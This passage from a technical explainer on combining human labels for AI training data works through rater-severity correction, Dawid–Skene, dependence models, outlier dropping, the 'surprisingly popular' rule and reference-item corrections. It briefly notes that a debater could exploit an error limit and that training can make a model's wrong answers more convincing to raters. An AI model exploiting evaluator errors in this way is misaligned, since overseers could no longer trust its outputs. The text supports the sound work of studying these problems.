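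The limit may also give Bob too much power. If the questions that bear on a claim make up less than 1 per cent of all possible questions, he could replace the answers to all of them.

Choosing the fraction is also difficult, because many of the questions have no known answer. A larger team with more time and expertise could estimate it roughly by rechecking a sample. Alternatively, the developer could raise the fraction until debates stop producing useful results and then lower it slightly. This would keep debate usable, but the chosen fraction could be smaller than people's real error rate.

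## Combining the labels when errors are not independent

An average or a majority vote treats every rater alike. Individual labels show which raters are strict, which tend to agree with each other, and on which items a few disagree with the rest. Several methods use this information to get better training data from the same labels. But most of these methods reduce only errors that differ between raters, and some give a shared error more influence.

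### Correcting for strict raters

The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, corrects scores for severity by estimating how strict each rater is and how good each answer is at the same time. It describes the odds that a rater gives a score of k rather than k − 1:

ln(odds) = θ − d − λ − τₖ

Here θ is the quality of the answer, d the difficulty of the criterion (such as accuracy or coherence), λ the rater's severity, and τₖ the threshold for reaching score k. If the other terms add up to 1, a rater of average severity (λ = 0) is about 2.7 times as likely to give the higher score as the lower one, while a rater with λ = 1 is equally likely to give either. The thresholds can also differ between raters, to describe someone who uses only the middle of the scale.

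*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied this model to 15 raters' scores for news summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI models. In the raw averages, T5 ranked first among the AI models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of the two had received scores from a severe rater who also avoided the ends of the scale.

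The researchers call this a proof of concept. They fitted the model to each source separately, because the data could not support a joint fit. Each fit therefore has its own zero point, which makes the new ranking less certain.

The correction works only if raters' assignments overlap. If one group scores answers that nobody else scores, low marks could mean strict raters or bad answers.

Suppose that general severity accounts for 0.4 of the P of 1.0 in the running example. Removing it completely would lower the mean squared error of one rating from 2.0 to 1.6, but would lower the error of a ten-rater average only from 0.65 to 0.61. S stays at 0.5, since the model measures each rater's severity relative to the other raters and cannot detect leniency that all of them share. The model also misses the rater who marks down only lists. As *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026)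 points out, such models typically assume that a rater is equally severe towards everything, which may be unrealistic.

An estimate of severity from a few ratings is itself noisy, so correcting for all of it can add error. Shrinkage solves this by applying only a fraction of the estimated correction:

fraction = τ²/(τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance of true severity between raters and V is the sampling variance of one rater's estimate. In the example τ² is 0.4, and V is about 1.1/n after n items if the other raters' average is precise. A rater who seems one point too strict after three items should get a correction of about half a point. After 11 items, the correction should be 0.8 points.

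*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applied shrinkage to a reward model's predictions of people's scores. Each person gets an offset for how generously they score overall and a slope for how far apart they place good and bad answers. Raj tested the method on 1,394 people in PRISM, a public dataset of conversations rated from 0 to 100. The typical error in predicting a person's scores was 25.5 points with one offset and slope for everybody, 23.7 with separate ones for each person, and 23.3 with shrinkage.

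Most of the improvement over a single offset and slope came from knowing how generously each person scored, since it remained even when the reward model's scores carried no information about the answers. The correction left the reward model's accuracy at choosing the preferred answer unchanged, at 68.3 per cent, because adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number do not change the order of the answers. Raj also used each person's own score as the target, so a person who overrates fluent proofs counts as correct.

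When the target is a population's opinion, learning how each person uses the scale can reduce the number of raters needed. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 1,020 questions about social attitudes from 39 crowd workers in Thailand, and used some workers' answers to predict the others'. A trained model needed about 44 per cent fewer people than a simple averaging method on a five-point scale and 54 per cent fewer on an 11-point scale, but hardly any fewer on yes-or-no questions. The experiment couldn't measure shared error because the workers' own opinions were the target.

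### The Dawid–Skene method

For categories such as valid and invalid, the classic method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to estimate how often observers make mistakes in patients' records when nobody knows the true answers. The method goes as follows:

1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
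2. Compare each rater's labels with these guesses to estimate the rater's error rate.
3. Work out the labels again, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

If errors are independent and a rater is wrong with probability e, the right weight for that rater's label is ln((1 − e)/e). The full method uses probabilities instead of definite guesses in step 1 and estimates a separate error rate for each true label.

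The method can help when raters differ in skill. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated annotators labelling product names. With three labels per item, the method scored 0.887 for recovering the true labels, compared with 0.854 for a majority vote. The study used no human labels, so it did not test the method on the errors that real raters share.

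Suppose five raters judge 20 proofs, half of them valid. Four of the proofs are misleading. Two are fluent but have a gap, and two are clumsy but sound. Raters A, B and C judge by fluency and get all four wrong, and each also gets one other proof wrong. D and E check the reasoning and get the four misleading proofs right, but each gets two other proofs wrong. These seven other mistakes are all on different proofs.

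A majority vote gets the 16 ordinary proofs right and the four misleading ones wrong, by three votes to two. The method then uses these majority labels to estimate each rater's error rate.

| Rater | Real errors | Errors against the majority | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, each | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | ln(19) = 2.94 |
| D and E, each | 2 of 20 | 6 of 20 | ln(7/3) = 0.85 |

A, B and C now score as the best raters, because raters are scored against labels that contain the mistakes these three share. On a misleading proof, their three votes now outweigh the other two by 8.83 to 1.69. If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the calculated odds are about 1,260 to 1 in favour of the wrong label. No label changes in this round, so repeating the steps changes nothing.

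Measuring the error rates on reference items would fix this example. A, B and C would each get a weight of 1.10, and D and E would each get 2.20. On the misleading proofs, the two careful raters would outweigh the other three by 4.39 to 3.30, and all 20 labels would be right. But if five raters rather than three judged by fluency, they would outweigh the careful raters by 5.49 to 4.39. Accurate error rates are not enough if the method treats a shared mistake as independent evidence from each rater.

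### Modelling which raters err together

One remedy is to find groups of raters who make the same mistakes and stop treating their votes as independent. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) assumes that each classifier, which corresponds to a rater here, follows one of several hidden sources that err independently of each other. Classifiers that follow the same source can share its errors.

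They detect the groups from the covariances between raters' votes. When both labels are about equally common, the covariance of two raters' votes is roughly the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. In the example, it is 0.8 for A and B, 0.6 for D and E, and 0.3 for a pair with one rater from each group.

If all the raters erred independently, the covariance between A's and B's votes times that between D's and E's would equal the covariance between A's and E's votes times that between D's and B's. Here the products are 0.48 and 0.09, a difference of 0.39. The method computes this difference for many sets of four raters and groups the raters whose votes depart most from independence.

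This shows that A, B and C belong in one group and D and E in another, but it doesn't show which group is right. If each group gets one vote, the misleading proofs end in a tie, so the developer knows which four proofs to send to an expert.

The method has demanding requirements. Jaffe and colleagues' guarantee for their grouping score assumes that every rater does better than chance, and it gives no useful bound with three groups or fewer. The developer also needs enough items labelled by the same people to estimate the covariances. One of the researchers' applications used more than 100 programs that made predictions about over 100,000 places in DNA. The method also can't detect gaps that everyone in the pool misses, because there is no second group to compare them with.

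Other methods model the dependence directly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives each pair of raters a parameter for their tendency to vote together. In the most general version, this tendency can depend on the true label, so the amount of agreement is evidence about the label. In one constructed example, each judge votes yes half the time whatever the true label, but the judges vote together much more when it is yes. A method that assumes independence gets no information from these votes, but one that uses how strongly the judges agree becomes almost always right as the number of judges grows.

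Ten raters form 45 pairs, and a separate set of pairwise parameters for each of the two true labels brings the total to 90. A small labelling job may not have enough data to estimate them. The researchers report better results than the classical methods gave on three real tasks, but the judges were six AI models, not humans.

It can be worth modelling dependence among people too. *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) presents another model of dependence, this one for crowd workers. It had the highest average accuracy of ten methods on 17 real datasets.

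### Dropping the labels that disagree

A simpler approach is to discard outliers. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference compared two answers on a scale from −3 to 3. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair, rounded their average, and dropped the 10 per cent of pairs on which those three labels spanned more than two points. Agreement, measured by a version of κ that penalizes large differences more, rose from 0.489 to 0.843, and to 0.878 after they also removed pairs with a rounded average of zero.

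The researchers wanted to avoid training on pairs for which they could not confidently estimate a preference. Dropping outliers should also remove careless clicks. But agreement would rise even if the labels were random, because the rule keeps the labels that agree most. If five people chose between two labels by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so keeping the three most similar labels would give perfect agreement.

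Suppose five annotators compare a clumsy correct proof with a fluent one that has a gap. Three prefer the fluent proof and give it 2, 2 and 3. Two notice the gap and each answer −3. The rule keeps 2, 2 and 3, so the pair enters the training data with a clear preference for the faulty proof. The average of all five labels is 0.2, which would have rounded to zero, and the researchers would have excluded the pair.

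In the earlier voting example, 20 per cent of items mislead most raters. With five raters per proof, at least one rater would disagree with the majority on 49 per cent of the proofs, and the minority would be right on 28 per cent of those. When the vote is three to two, the minority would be right 45 per cent of the time.

In that example, discarding the minority's labels would remove the best evidence of where the pool goes wrong. Only 15 per cent of the proofs have a three-to-two vote. If an expert rechecked just those and made no mistakes, accuracy would rise from 82.6 to 89.4 per cent. A developer who removes outliers should at least keep the original labels and check a sample of the discarded ones.

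### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Sometimes the people who are right know that most others are wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use this knowledge by asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the answer that is more common than people predicted on average.

One of the questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it as a large historic city. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and expect to be in the minority.

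In the researchers' simple model of this question, two thirds vote yes. The yes voters predict on average that 6/7 of people will vote yes, and the no voters predict 5/7. The average prediction is

(2/3 × 6/7) + (1/3 × 5/7) = 17/21,

or 81 per cent. The actual share, 67 per cent, is lower, so yes is less popular than people expected and the rule chooses no, which is correct.

Asking how confident people are would not reveal the correct answer. The yes voters in the model are 2/3 confident and the no voters 5/6, so yes still wins when votes are weighted by confidence. A second constructed question, about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, has exactly the same votes and confidence levels, but yes is correct. Only people's predictions of the vote distinguish the two questions. For Columbia, they predict an average of 42 per cent yes, so the actual 67 per cent is surprisingly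 high.

The rule made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 items, which included state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The reduction was 48 per cent for state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge.

These figures may be too optimistic for an ordinary labelling job. Each state-capital question named the state's largest city, an obvious trap. The researchers also chose the general-knowledge questions so that the majority had been wrong about roughly half of them in pilot tests.

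The art results show how shared background knowledge can distort a vote. Most people assume that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts this assumption once for every voter. For a work worth $100,000, an average professional correctly judged that it cost more than $30,000 about 30 per cent of the time, but a majority of professionals did so only 10 per cent of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for "expensive" from half to about a quarter.

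Whether the rule works depends on what the minority believes about the other raters. Suppose 30 per cent of raters notice a gap in a proof, while the other 70 per cent call it valid and expect 90 per cent of raters to agree. If those who notice the gap predict that 60 per cent will call the proof valid, the average prediction is 81 per cent. The actual share is only 70 per cent, so the rule correctly chooses "invalid". But if they think the gap is obvious and predict only 10 per cent, the average prediction falls to 66 per cent. "Valid" is then more popular than predicted, so the rule wrongly chooses it.

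The rule also fails if the evidence itself is misleading or nobody has noticed the fault. If people find the predictions too difficult and answer 50 per cent, the result moves towards the majority vote. On the general-knowledge questions, 81 per cent of average predictions were between 40 and 60 per cent, so the rule could improve only a little on the majority vote.

The theoretical guarantee assumes an unlimited number of ideal respondents, but with five raters, the share of votes can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. Each rater also has to answer two questions per item. A developer should test the rule on reference items before paying for predictions on the whole dataset.

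### Correcting errors with reference items

The methods so far infer errors from the raters' answers. Reference items, which the pilot study already requires, let the developer measure shared error directly and subtract some of it.

To estimate the average score of a set of answers, researchers can find the target values for a random sample of them, then subtract the sample's mean gap between ratings and targets from the average rating of the whole set. Suppose a pool of ten raters scores everything half a point too high, on top of the errors in the running example. With 100 reference items, the standard error of the mean gap is √(0.65/100), or about 0.08 points. Subtracting the gap therefore removes nearly all of the bias from the average, including the part that every rater shares.

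The same correction does little for individual items if the error is concentrated in a few of them. The earlier pool overrates one item in eighteen by three points, so its mean gap is 3/18 = 0.17. Subtracting that from every score leaves the overrated item 2.83 points too high and makes the others 0.17 too low. S falls only from 0.50 to 0.47.

To correct individual items, the developer needs a model that predicts the gap from features of the item, such as length or fluency. Suppose, as before, that half of S comes from raters giving longer answers more points. The developer can use the reference items to fit a straight line that predicts the gap from length, then subtract the predicted gap from every item's score.

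With 50 reference items and ten raters, estimating the line adds an error of about 2 × (0.25 + 0.15)/50 = 0.016. S then falls from 0.5 to about 0.27, which is lower than adding raters from the same pool could make it. Adding features unrelated to the error would only add noise, so the developer should test the model on reference items that were not used to fit it.

For votes, reference items can show how far to trust each split. If 8–3 majorities are right only about half the time, as in the earlier example with eleven raters, a developer could leave items with that split out of the training data or send them to an expert.

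All these corrections assume that the reference items resemble the items they correct. A random sample ensures this at first. But training can make the model's wrong answers more convincing, as it did in Wen and colleagues' study, so the developer has to draw new reference items as the model changes.

| Method | Data needed | Error removed | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity and scale correction | Rater identifiers and overlapping assignments | General severity and individual use of the scale | Shared error, occasion noise and individual errors on particular items |
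| Dawid–Skene | Several labels per item from identifiable raters | Some independent error, by giving better raters more weight | Shared error, which can gain weight |
| Models of dependence | Many items labelled by the same people, with several groups that err differently | Some errors shared within one group | Errors common to all groups |
| Dropping outliers | Several labels per item | Careless mistakes | Shared error, and the minority's correct labels are lost |
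| Surprisingly popular rule | An answer and a prediction from each rater | Shared errors that an informed minority expects others to make | Errors that nobody notices or whose frequency the minority underestimates |
| Mean gap on reference items | A random sample with target values | Constant bias, including in an overall average | Shared errors that vary between items |
| Model of the gap | Reference items and features that predict the error | Shared error linked to those features | Shared error that the features do not predict |
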